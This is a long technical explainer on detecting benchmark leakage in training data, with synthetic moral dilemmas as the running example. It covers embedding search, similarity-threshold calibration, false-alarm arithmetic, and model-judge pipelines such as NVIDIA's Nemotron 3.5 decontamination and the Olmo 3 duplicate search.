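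Spiesberger and colleagues kept only chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. The invented nurse dilemma has 27 words, so a training example containing nothing else would probably be too short to include in the search. A single copy of it in a 2,048-token chunk would score roughly 0.13 in the simplified calculation.

### Direction and language

The search can start from the evaluation items or from the training examples. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a language model for cybersecurity, describes building an index of embeddings for the training corpus and querying it with each benchmark sample. The Nemotron 3.5 pipeline instead compares each training example with every benchmark question.

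Searching from the evaluation items or from the training examples gives the same result if the screen keeps every pair above a threshold, because cosine similarity is symmetric. (Some models embed queries and documents differently, which breaks the symmetry.) The direction matters when the screen keeps a fixed number of neighbours. Starting from the evaluation items ensures that a person or model reviews the closest matches for every item. Starting from the training examples suits data that arrives in batches. However, if the screen keeps only the nearest item for each example, an example that leaks two similar dilemmas from the evaluation will be matched to only one of them.

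Whether the search can find translations depends on the embedding model. An English-only model may place the Spanish version of the nurse dilemma far from the original. Babakhin and colleagues designed llama-embed-nemotron-8b for multilingual and cross-lingual tasks, and NVIDIA evaluated another of its models, Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, in 34 languages, including Spanish. Picking out one dilemma among many on the same theme is a stricter test than finding a relevant document in another language, so good retrieval results don't show how well either model would find a translated dilemma.

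### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues made most of these choices when they searched the Olmo 3 data for duplicates. Their search covered more text than earlier studies of semantic duplicates.

| Dataset | Contents | Portion embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Main pretraining text | 1% |
| Dolmino | Higher-quality text for later pretraining | 1% |
| Dolci SFT | 2 million prompts with responses | All |
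| Dolci DPO | 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses | All |
| Dolci RL | 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning | All |

The 1% samples preserve the mix of sources and exclude long-context data. The paper gives their total size as around 260GB, which is more than the sizes it lists for the separate datasets suggest. A text that occurs once in the pretraining data had only about a 1 in 100 chance of entering the sample, so the search is much more informative about post-training, the stage where a developer would normally use synthetic dilemmas.

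The team embedded all of this with llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which ranked second at the time on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard comparison of embedding models. They computed the cosine similarity between every embedded training text and every item in the MBPP, CodeForces, MuSR and ZebraLogic benchmarks.

Each MBPP item consists of a task description and a Python solution. The team split these two parts for the comparison with pretraining data and joined them for post-training data, to match its prompt-and-response format. One of the duplicates from Dolmino shows why the format matters. The MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training text is such a function with a short note on its input and output, but no request to write it. The function also calls itself on each inner list, while the MBPP solution uses a stack.

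For a value evaluation, the equivalent would be to match each dilemma against the narrative part of the training example. Joining isn't possible when the evaluation item has no official answer to join on.

For each MBPP and CodeForces item, the team then took the 0.1% of texts in each dataset with the highest similarity. In a dataset of 2 million examples, that is about 2,000 candidates per item, which is too many to judge, so they passed either the top 100 or a random 100 to a model judge. The top 100 are more useful for checking whether an item has any duplicate. A random 100 better shows how common duplicates are among near neighbours, which the team needed to know to estimate a natural dose.

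Keeping the 0.1% of training examples most similar to an evaluation item adapts the similarity cutoff to each item and dataset, but it always returns candidates, even for MuSR, where the team found no duplicates.

The verbatim copies of ZebraLogic puzzles were in the reinforcement learning data. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers had concentrated their string matching on midtraining, a late stage of pretraining, and on the long-context data drawn from the same pools. That may be why they missed the copies. Spiesberger and colleagues report that the Olmo team has since fixed the error.

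### Alternatives to embedding whole texts

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, present a method that lies between string matching and embeddings. It gives each word its own vector and looks for runs of words in the corpus that resemble the query word by word, in the same order. A search for "olympics gold medalist" therefore also finds "olympics silver medalist". If *c*ᵢ is the cosine similarity of the words in position *i*, the similarity of two runs is

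1 − log_β (1 + Σᵢ (β^(1−*c*ᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000.

The similarity score for two phrases depends mainly on their worst-matching words. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the similarity is 0.63 between "gold" and "bronze", 0.85 between "medal" and "medals", and about 0.62 for the whole phrase. The method can still match phrases with added or missing words, and the penalty is smaller for uninformative words such as "the".

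Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, for every run of 10 tokens in each benchmark question. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its runs had a match scoring 0.6 or higher. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Allowing inexact matches added 36, of which the team confirmed 29 by hand. Eighteen of these had small changes in wording or punctuation, such as an extra comma, and 11 had different numbers. One MATH question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, while the web page has 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

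These gains are modest and limited to text close to the original. The method works one word at a time, so it can't connect "U.S." with "United States". It would probably find the version of the dilemma with the day nurse, where most words stay in place, but miss the light rewording, in which "takes leftover painkillers" becomes "has been pocketing unused pain medication". It has little chance of finding the version with the museum guard.

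Developers can also filter training examples by source rather than by text. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traces the models and datasets behind several open releases. It reports that for Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA dropped every software-engineering example taken from a code repository that also appears in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. A developer of synthetic dilemmas could similarly record which seeds went into each prompt and drop everything generated from a held-out item. That would remove the guard's story even if it barely resembles the nurse's, provided that the item was in the prompt and not just memorized by the generator.

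## Where should the similarity threshold be set?

Published screens that keep every pair above a fixed similarity use thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. These thresholds are not directly comparable, because the same cosine similarity means different things with different embedding models and on different subjects. None comes from a test on moral dilemmas.

### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. On HumanEval, the programming test, they used 0.6 with a small general-purpose embedding model and 0.9 with embeddings from CodeLlama. They also plotted the similarity between questions within individual MMLU subjects. Questions in abstract algebra are so alike that a threshold of 0.4 would flag many harmless pairs. A threshold of 0.8 suits algebra, but it makes reworded sociology questions hard to find. A set of dilemmas could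 easily have the same problem if, say, its hospital stories resemble each other more than its family stories do.

The differences between models can be even larger. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six widely used embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, 24.5% of the pairs had a human rating of 0.8 or higher. With one model, 17.5% of the pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8; with another, 84.5% did. Pairs with a cosine similarity close to 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another.

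This happens because training crowds a model's embeddings into a narrow region, so even unrelated texts can have a high similarity. How high depends partly on τ, the small constant in the training loss described earlier. The model e5-base-v2, one of the two with the most inflated scores, was trained with τ set to 0.01. At that value, a lead of only 0.05 in cosine similarity makes the right passage's term in the loss about 150 times as large as a wrong passage's, so training then does little to push the wrong passages further away.

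The six models nevertheless ranked the pairs in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. Tacheny therefore left the embeddings alone and fitted a function for each model that converts its cosine similarity *s* into a human rating. The simplest of the three types tested was

g(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*)))

where *a* and *b* come from 5,749 other rated pairs. On the raw scores, a threshold of 0.8 gave a precision between 29.0% and 73.4% depending on the model, counting a pair as truly similar if people rated it at 0.8 or higher. On the converted scores, the precision was between 78.9% and 85.9% for every model and every type of function.

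Converting the scores lets a developer change models without changing the threshold, but it doesn't help a model distinguish leaks from harmless neighbours. The function always increases, so the pairs stay in the same order and some threshold on the raw scores would select the same ones. The converted scale also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. The converted scores no longer matched the human ratings on two datasets whose raters had different instructions. A developer screening dilemmas would need ratings of whether one dilemma reuses another, because raters asked about general similarity would probably give a fairly high score to the nurse item and the story of the wrong dose.

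### Thresholds in use

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* started with a similarity band from 0.75 to 0.95, then raised the lower limit to 0.8 because cybersecurity texts tend to score high against each other whether or not they overlap. It describes this choice as empirical and reports that a model judge checked a subset of the matches, but it gives no precision or recall for any threshold.

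Their results suggest that precision varied widely. In Tülu 3, a public dataset for post-training, the embedding search flagged matches for 83.0% of GSM8K's items, and the judge confirmed matches for 4.4%. For HumanEval, the figures were 100% and 46.3%. In Primus-Reasoning, a dataset built partly from the security benchmark CTIBench, they were 91.5% and 74.9% for one of the CTIBench tests. The confirmed shares may be too low if the judge did not see every match, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between benchmarks.

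One of the report's example matches, with a similarity above 0.75, shows the kind of pair that a low threshold counts as a match. The benchmark question asks what security problem a developer might cause by comparing two strings with "==". The training example asks for the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript.

A screen for reworded items also doesn't need the upper limit of 0.95. The developers discarded pairs above it because exact matching should already have found them. That holds for copies, but a light rewording could score 0.96 and still share too few words for string matching to catch it.

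Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.85 with the embedding model NV-Embed-v2 in *OPTIMSYN*, which presents a method for generating synthetic training data in subjects such as history and medicine. They describe no calibration of the threshold. The check compared the evaluation benchmarks with the validation set that guided the generation, so it did not test the synthetic examples. The contamination scores from the embedding check were all below 0.01. Without an estimate of recall at 0.85, these scores could mean either that the two sets hardly overlap or that the threshold was too high to detect the overlap.

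A high threshold can miss nearly all duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.8 with UniXcoder, an embedding model for code, and removed only 0.20% of the MBPP duplicates they had confirmed. They had found those duplicates with a different embedding model, which may have put UniXcoder at a disadvantage.

Calibration does not guarantee a good result either. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) uses a similarity threshold to decide whether a model extracted the same hypothesis from an article as a human reader did. The researchers labelled pairs by hand and chose 0.89, which gave the highest F1 with their Gemini embedding model, but that F1 was only 0.72. One mismatched pair scored 0.875, just under the threshold. The human reader's hypothesis was that offering people an alternative option would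 influence them covertly, while the model's was about how people respond to political conspiracy statements. The two share little beyond the phrase "covert influence", much as the wrong-dose story and the nurse item share a hospital and a colleague who makes a mistake.

### A calibration curve for coding tasks

The most detailed calibration for leakage comes from the Olmo 3 search. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 128,408 pairs of a training text and a test item into 30 bands by cosine similarity and plotted the share of semantic duplicates in each band.

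| Cosine similarity | Share of pairs that were duplicates |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.35 | Under 1% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Rises steeply |
| Above 0.8 | 60–85% |

They suggest a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, around the point where the curve rises fastest. That point has no special significance for a developer, because it doesn't account for the harm done by a missed leak or a false alarm. The band from 0.4 to 0.5 also contains duplicates, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss them all.

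The curve applies to llama-embed-nemotron-8b and probably not to other models, given how much models differ. It covers only coding tasks and may describe MBPP alone, because the number of pairs is close to the 257 × 5 × 100 expected from sampling 100 matches for each of MBPP's 257 test tasks in each of the five datasets. The labels came from a model judge rather than people.

The curve also can't show how many duplicates a threshold misses overall, because it counts only duplicates among the most similar 0.1% of each dataset. This limitation matters most for scenario-level reuse, where similarity is likely to be lowest.

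There is almost no evidence for choosing a threshold for stories. A threshold of 0.5 would have correctly returned nothing for MuSR, where the team found no duplicates, but this doesn't show how a real duplicate of a mystery would score. When the team compared their own synthetic duplicates with the original items, cosine similarity usually separated duplicates from other pairs better than measures of shared words did, but they did not derive a threshold for stories from this.

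Even with the same model and the same kind of text, the curve would change with the number of leaks. Suppose 80% of the pairs in some similarity band are duplicates, or four duplicates for every harmless pair. If duplicates were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, the band would have 0.4 duplicates for every harmless pair, and about 29% of its pairs would be duplicates. Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate in the Olmo 3 data, but a set of synthetic dilemmas might contain far fewer leaks. A similarity that usually indicates a duplicate in code might then usually indicate a false alarm in the dilemmas.

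### Why most flagged examples can be false alarms

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 training examples, 400 of which leak an evaluation item, and a screen flags 90% of the leaks and 1% of the clean examples. The screen finds 360 leaks, but it also flags 9,996 of the 999,600 clean examples. Its precision is 360 / (360 + 9,996), or about 3.5%, so a reviewer would read about 29 flagged examples for each real leak.

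In general, if π is the share of training examples that are leaks, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table shows what the formula gives for the same million examples at lower false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,996 | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 78.3% |

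The table is optimistic because it assumes recall stays at 90%. In practice, a developer lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, and a higher threshold also misses more real leaks.

Whether a precision of 3.5% is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged examples. Deleting them all would remove only about 1% of the data, but the false alarms would mostly be the examples closest in subject to the evaluation. Deletion could therefore remove most of the training data on a topic such as loyalty between colleagues.

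These figures assume that 1% is the chance of flagging a clean example after comparing it with the whole evaluation. A developer who measures false positives on individual pairs will get a much smaller number, because each training example has a separate chance of matching every item. If a screen wrongly flags a pair with probability *p*, and the evaluation has *n* items, the chance that it flags a clean example at least once is

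1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

if the comparisons are independent. With *p* = 1/10,000 and *n* = 500, this is about 4.9%. In the example above, the screen would flag nearly 49,000 clean examples along with the 360 leaks, and the precision would fall to about 0.7%. To keep the rate for each example at 1%, the rate for each pair would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

The comparisons are unlikely to be independent, because dilemmas on a shared theme resemble each other. A training example that wrongly matches one item about loyalty will often match others, so the same number of false pairs involves fewer examples. A developer who deletes matching examples will therefore delete fewer by mistake, but a judge that reviews pairs still has about 50,000 false ones to check.

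The same arithmetic applies if developers replace the similarity threshold with a small classifier trained to recognise semantic duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend. Their own classifier for MBPP had a precision of 97.7% and a recall of 89.3% on 560 test pairs, but a quarter of those pairs were duplicates. It wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 others, or 0.7%. With the same error rates, its precision on the million examples above would be under 5%. It would probably do better, since the test pairs presumably came from the close matches the team had labelled and most training examples are easier to rule out. Still, a classifier's precision is hard to interpret without knowing the share of leaks in its test set.

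### Choosing a threshold for dilemmas

Since no published value applies to dilemmas, a developer has to calibrate one. The steps below are a proposal assembled from the problems above.

1. Divide the evaluation items into two groups, one for setting the threshold and one for testing it.
2. For each item in the first group, produce leaks at every degree of reuse, from light rewording to scenario-level reuse, and label each with its degree. Use the same generator and prompts as the real training data, so that the style matches.
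3. Add hard negatives, which are examples that resemble an item without reusing it, such as the wrong-dose story. The best ones are close matches from the real training data that human readers have judged to be clean.
4. Embed everything with the model, chunk length and text format that the real search will use.
5. For each degree of reuse, plot recall against precision as the threshold changes. Calculate precision for the share of leaks expected in the training data, since the labelled set will contain far more.
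6. Decide what share of leaks may get through at each degree, and take the highest threshold that stays within it.
7. Apply this threshold unchanged to the second group of items, using pairs from a different writer or generator.

Hard negatives, which are pairs of questions that share a subject but aren't rewordings of each other, are easy to neglect. When Yang and colleagues compared detection methods, their clean pairs were all random, and almost any threshold can reject a random pair. Their example from high-school US history shows that it is harder to tell a reworded question from other questions on the same subject. A threshold that looks excellent on random pairs may therefore flag far too much in a corpus full of dilemmas.

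Step 6 sets a limit on missed leaks instead of maximizing F1. F1 gives equal weight to missed leaks and false alarms, but the model judge that reads the flagged pairs afterward can correct only the false alarms, because it never sees the leaks that the search missed.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose the first group has 200 light rewordings and the developer accepts missing 5% of them. The developer sorts the 200 similarities and sets the threshold at the eleventh lowest, say 0.71, so that ten rewordings fall below it. If 120 of 200 scenario-level pairs also fall below 0.71, the screen misses 60% of that group. Lowering the threshold to 0.48 might catch nearly all of them, but it might also flag most stories set in a hospital. In that case no threshold works for scenario-level reuse, and the developer needs another method, such as recording which seeds went into each prompt.

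The size of the labelled set limits how precisely the test can measure error rates. With 200 pairs, a measured recall of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Measuring false-positive rates takes much more data. If a screen flags none of *n* clean pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean pairs. The developer can avoid reading them all by running the screen on a random sample of pairs from the real data and reading only those it flags, because an unflagged pair can't be a false positive.

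*An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) describes a way to set a threshold without labelled data. For each embedding model, the method tries 200 thresholds and counts the pairs of functions that exceed the threshold and also pass four other checks. It then picks the highest threshold that gives the maximum count. Across models, the largest threshold picked was 1.73 times the smallest. For dilemmas, a model judge could replace the four checks. But the method keeps every pair that passes, so if the judge wrongly confirmed even one pair with low similarity, the threshold could drop a lot.

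### One threshold, one per item, or a fixed number of neighbours

A single threshold for the whole evaluation is the simplest choice, and it works well enough if every item has about the same number of harmless neighbours. When that number varies, as it does between algebra and sociology in MMLU, a single threshold produces many false alarms for some items and misses real leaks of others.

Developers of semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is close enough to an old one, also have to choose a similarity threshold. Tacheny cites work by Schroeder and colleagues, who showed that no single fixed threshold guarantees a correct answer and learned a separate one for each stored prompt. An evaluation item has no stream of user questions to learn from. A developer could instead compare each item with a large set of dilemmas that cannot contain leaks, such as dilemmas people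 wrote before the evaluation existed, and set the item's threshold so that only 1 in 10,000 of them exceeds it.

That approach gives every item about the same false-positive rate, but recall varies between items. An item on a common theme gets a high threshold, so the screen may miss some of its rewordings. The reference set also needs to resemble the synthetic data in style, or the real false-positive rate will be higher than planned.

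The third option is to skip the threshold and pass a fixed number of each item's nearest neighbours to a judge. This makes the number of pairs to judge predictable, since 500 items with 100 neighbours each always make 50,000 pairs. But it is hard to choose how many neighbours to pass. In the Olmo 3 data, one neighbour was enough to find a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP tasks, but CodeForces problems often needed many more. When Yang and colleagues screened CodeAlpaca, they passed only the nearest example for each test item to GPT-4, which can show which items leaked but isn't enough to clean a dataset.

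For dilemmas, combining a threshold with a minimum number of neighbours seems most sensible, though nobody has tested this. For each item, the judge could read every pair above a fairly low threshold set for that item, or the item's 20 nearest neighbours if fewer than 20 pairs are above it. If the judge still finds leaks near the bottom of an item's list, the developer should extend the list until the judge stops finding them.

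## What does a model judge add, and how reliable is it?

A search wide enough to catch most leaks also returns many harmless examples, and similarity scores don't show which are which. Telling them apart requires reading each example alongside the evaluation item it matched. A developer may have tens of thousands of these pairs, so the usual solution is a model judge, a language model that receives both texts and a description of what counts as leakage.

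Yang and colleagues presented this two-stage design in 2023 as the "LLM decontaminator". It has four steps.

1. For each test item, run an embedding search and take the *k* training examples with the highest similarity.
2. Insert the item and one of these examples into a fixed prompt, and have a strong model such as GPT-4 answer "True" if the example might be a rewording of the item and "False" if not.
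3. If the answer is "True", add the pair to a list of contaminated pairs.
4. Repeat for all *k* examples and every test item, then return the list.

LMSYS's *Catch me if you can!*, a blog post by the same researchers, describes the tool they released. The tool uses Sentence-BERT, a family of embedding models, to search and GPT-4 to judge, but users can replace either.

The judge can reject a candidate but can't recover a leak that the search missed, so the recall of the whole screen is

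(share of leaks the search retrieves) × (share of retrieved leaks the judge accepts)

In the invented example from the last section, a threshold of 0.71 missed 120 of 200 scenario-level pairs. A perfect judge reading the other 80 would leave the screen's recall at 40%, and a judge that identified 90% of them as leaks would lower it to 36%.

The judge improves precision. In the earlier case of a million training examples, the search flagged 360 leaks and 9,996 clean examples, a precision of about 3.5%. The table shows what remains if a judge reads one pair for each flagged example and confirms 96% of the leaks.

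| Share of clean pairs the judge accepts | Leaks kept | Clean examples kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 346 | 550 | 39% |
| 1% | 346 | 100 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 346 | 10 | 97% |

Even a mediocre judge helps a great deal, but how much it helps depends heavily on how often it wrongly flags clean pairs as matches. In Yang and colleagues' MMLU tests, the judge was the only method without false positives. Their clean pairs were random, however, so this is weak evidence of how a judge would handle harder ones.

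### The prompt sets the definition

One match that Yang and colleagues found in real data pairs an MMLU question with an example from a synthetic dataset. The MMLU question is which of four options describes a "nuclear family", and the training example is a request to define the term, followed by a one-paragraph answer. The example is not quite a rewording of the question, but it gives away the answer. Whether a judge should count such a pair as a match depends on what the developer wants to remove, which the prompt has to specify.

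In their search of the Olmo 3 data, Spiesberger and colleagues wrote separate prompts with different standards for the two coding benchmarks.

| | MBPP prompt | CodeForces prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Do both texts describe the same programming task? | Could seeing the training problem help a model solve the test problem? |
| The training task includes the test task | Duplicate | Related |
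| The training task covers only part of the test task | Not a duplicate | Related if the part is significant |
| Both need the same key insight | Not mentioned | Related |
| Both use only a common technique | Not mentioned | Unrelated |

A training problem that supplies one major step of a test problem would not meet the first prompt's criteria but could meet the second's. This may partly explain why pairs with different problem statements but the same algorithm were more common for CodeForces than for MBPP.

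The MBPP prompt also includes an instruction to compare tasks and ignore any solutions. One training text that the judge accepted is a short function, apparently in C, for the volume of a sphere. C evaluates 4/3 as the whole number 1, so the function returns three quarters of the right volume, but the pair still counts as equivalent because the task is the same. A developer screening dilemmas similarly has to decide whether the judge should ignore the response. A judge that ignores it will treat the museum guard's story the same way whether the guard reports his friend or keeps quiet, and will miss a dilemma that appears only in the response.

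With the prompt described in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, a judge classifies each match as either a true semantic overlap, such as a paraphrase or near-duplicate, or a false positive from unrelated content in the same domain. The guard's story fits neither category, so the judge would have to choose arbitrarily.

### NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5

NVIDIA built a more elaborate version of the two-stage design to check the post-training data of its Nemotron 3.5 models against 30 benchmarks.

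1. The pipeline reduces each training example to its problem statement and strips out recurring templates.
2. It compares the example with every benchmark question using two signals. Verbatim overlap is the share of the question's runs of 8 and 13 words that also appear in the example. Semantic overlap is the highest cosine similarity between any part of the example and any part of the question, where each part is 512 bytes long and overlaps the next by half.
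3. For each question, it shortlists the 20 examples with the highest combined score, plus the top two on each signal.
4. It sends a shortlisted pair to the judge if the semantic overlap is at least 0.75 or the verbatim overlap is at least 0.5.
5. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, writes a sentence of reasoning, then gives the pair a label, a severity from 0 to 4 and a confidence from 0 to 4.
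6. The pipeline removes the example if any of its pairs has a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or more.

The parts in step 2 are short enough to screen for dilemmas. The 27-word nurse item would fill almost a third of a part, so it would be much less diluted than in a 2,048-token chunk.

The judge chooses from six labels.

| Label | Relation between the two texts | Contaminating |
|---|---|---|
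| Direct copy | The example repeats the question with minor edits at most | Yes |
| Paraphrase | It poses the same specific problem with different wording or irrelevant details | Yes |
| Answer leakage | Solving the training problem yields the benchmark answer | Yes |
| Method leakage | The same method solves both, and only surface details or numbers differ | Yes |
| Style overlap | They share only a topic, field or format | No |
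| No contamination | Any similarity is a coincidence | No |

The judge rates severity separately from the label, according to how unfair an advantage the example would give. An example labeled as method leakage with a severity of 2 therefore stays in the training data. This lets the judge decide case by case on pairs like the one about Emil's and Diane's ages, which Yang and colleagues left open. But the decision depends on a score, and the prompt defines only the two ends of the scale, "harmless to keep" and "must be removed".

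The judge receives the two texts as labelled strings in a JSON object, with an instruction to treat them purely as text. This matters when the training data contains instructions. It would also help with dilemmas, since a judge might otherwise answer "Should he turn her in?" instead of comparing the stories.

#### The test on altered questions

NVIDIA tested the pipeline on questions from two benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, which gives AI agents tasks to complete on a command line, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It altered each question in 13 ways, at up to four strengths. Some alterations added typing errors or cut the text short. In others, a language model reworded, translated or generalised the question. The judge was a different model, so it could not recognise its own writing. NVIDIA also added unaltered questions in the same field from other benchmarks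 as distractors.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Altered questions | 4,361 | 9,702 |
| Altered questions the judge identified | 87.5% | 79.1% |
| Distractors | 731 | 12,032 |
| Distractors the judge flagged | 0 | 1 |

NVIDIA also broke down the results by type of alteration, this time counting a question as found if the judge or either similarity signal identified it. The pipeline found 97.2% of the reworded questions for Terminal-Bench and 93.2% for GPQA, 94.7% and 79.4% of the translations, and 73.6% and 65.0% of the generalised versions. NVIDIA considers these figures conservative because the strongest alterations often left too little of a question to identify it.

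These figures may reflect the judge's performance better than the whole pipeline's. The test used 13 alterations at several strengths, which produced about 50 versions of each question, but step 3 shortlists at most 24 examples per question. If that limit had applied to the whole test set, the judge could have received only about half the versions. So either the pipeline applies the limit separately to each batch of data, or the test did not use it.

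The single false alarm among 12,763 distractors is impressive, but NVIDIA did not write any distractor to resemble a particular question. The story of the wrong dose resembles the nurse item more closely than one physics question usually resembles another. NVIDIA also did not test scenario-level reuse like the museum guard's story, which replaces a question's particulars with new ones instead of removing them, as generalising does.

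#### What the pipeline removed

The pipeline removed 20,671 examples from the real data, or about 0.09% of it. Of these, 14,793 came from the fine-tuning data and 5,878 from the reinforcement learning data. The removed examples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. Most of the matched questions (1,254) came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The pipeline also found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

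String matching would have missed some of the removed examples. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, and in some of these the answer was a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A puzzle about travelling a short distance appeared in other languages with the distance changed from 500 metres to 50.

The judge flagged about 3% of the pairs it read as severely contaminated. If its false-positive rate is one in 12,763 clean pairs, as it was with the distractors, almost all of these flags are correct, but if the rate is 1%, about a third of them are mistakes. NVIDIA can't say which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody has reliable labels for the real data. The 30 benchmarks include BBQ, a test of social bias, but no collection of moral dilemmas.

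### Checking a judge against people

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled a sample of 190 pairs by hand, with roughly 20 in most categories, and compared these labels with the verdicts of their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran ten times on each pair. The table shows how often the judge counted a pair as a duplicate. In a "subset" pair, the test item is a special case or component of the training task, so solving the training task is enough to solve the test item. In a "superset" pair, the training task covers only part of the test item.

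| Human label | Should count as a duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Equivalent | Yes | 100% | 96.5% |
| Subset | Yes | 69.6% | 83.5% |
| Superset | No | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Related | No | 0% | – |
| Unrelated | No | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge accepted at least 96% of exact and equivalent pairs and at most 5.5% of non-duplicates in any category. It did worst on subset pairs, missing 30.4% for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. These estimates are rough. The CodeForces figure is seven of 23 pairs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

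Dilemmas can form subset pairs too. A long training story might follow a nurse through a whole week, with the stolen painkillers as one episode among several. Anyone reading for the overall plot could miss that episode. If judges handle such stories as they handle code, they would miss these pairs most often, but nobody has measured a leakage judge on dilemmas.

The team also measured how consistent the judge was across the ten runs, using Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.904 for MBPP. The CodeForces figure partly reflects pairs that the judge labelled "exact" in some runs and "equivalent" in others, which makes no difference to the screen.

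To reduce false positives, Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, review every pair that the first judge had flagged. They instructed it to judge whether the training problem supplies significant insight for a major part of the test problem, and gave it the first judge's reasoning with a warning that the reasoning may be wrong. A second pass can't recover the subset pairs that the first judge missed. Showing the second model the earlier reasoning may also make it more likely to agree, despite the warning, so an independent second opinion would be a better check.

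*BenchMarker* (2026) also compares judges with human labels, but its judges search the web to check whether a benchmark question is already online. The most reliable combination was GPT-5 with Google search, though here too a judge can only assess what the search returns.

#### Smaller classifiers

Calling a strong model for every pair is expensive, so Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller open models as classifiers on the judge's labels. One is the MBPP classifier from the last section. They trained each on about 13,000 pairs, 9% of which were duplicates.

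| | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Test pairs | 512 | 560 |
| Recall | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| Precision | 97.3% | 97.7% |

These figures measure agreement with the model judge's labels. If the judge missed a subset pair, the classifier learned to call such pairs clean, and the test counts those answers as correct. Recall against human labels is therefore probably lower. For example, if the judge finds 83.5% of MBPP subset pairs and the classifier finds 89.3% of those, the classifier finds about 75% of all MBPP subset pairs, plus any it catches that the judge missed.

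The team trained one classifier for each benchmark, so there is no evidence that either would work on the other benchmark, let alone on stories. A classifier for dilemmas would need several thousand labelled pairs, and a strong judge would probably have to label most of them. It would make sense to check that judge against human labels first.

### Order, repetition and length

Most research on the consistency of model judges studies judges that pick the better of two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test in which each judge saw 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. These are small models, and a leakage judge doesn't have to choose between the texts, so the figures don't apply directly to leakage judging.

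The order can still matter in coding, because a training task that includes the test task is a leak, but one that is only a part of the test task is not. A judge that mixes up the two texts will mistake a subset for a superset. Gemini made this mistake with 8.7% of the CodeForces subsets, though not necessarily because it mixed up the texts. Scenario-level reuse is symmetric, so if the guard's story reuses the nurse's, the nurse's also reuses the guard's. A developer can therefore run each pair of dilemmas in both orders and send any pair with conflicting verdicts to a person.

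A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures this with a flip rate, which is 1 minus the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. If a judge calls the guard's story a leak in seven of ten runs, the flip rate is 0.3. NVIDIA ran its judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but it also hides which pairs were close calls.

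According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), the comparisons behind most inconsistency in preference judging often matter least for ranking models. Putting two almost equally good models in the wrong order does little harm. Close calls matter more in a leakage screen, because the search has already discarded the easy pairs and the judge's main task is to separate scenario-level reuse from generic neighbours, which is likely to be difficult.

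#### Similarity scores from a judge

Some prompts call for a similarity score instead of a label. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models assign such scores. They took passages from Wikipedia and changed one sentence in each by adding a negation, replacing a name, or swapping "and" and "or". The models then rated how similar each altered passage was to the original, from 0 to 100.

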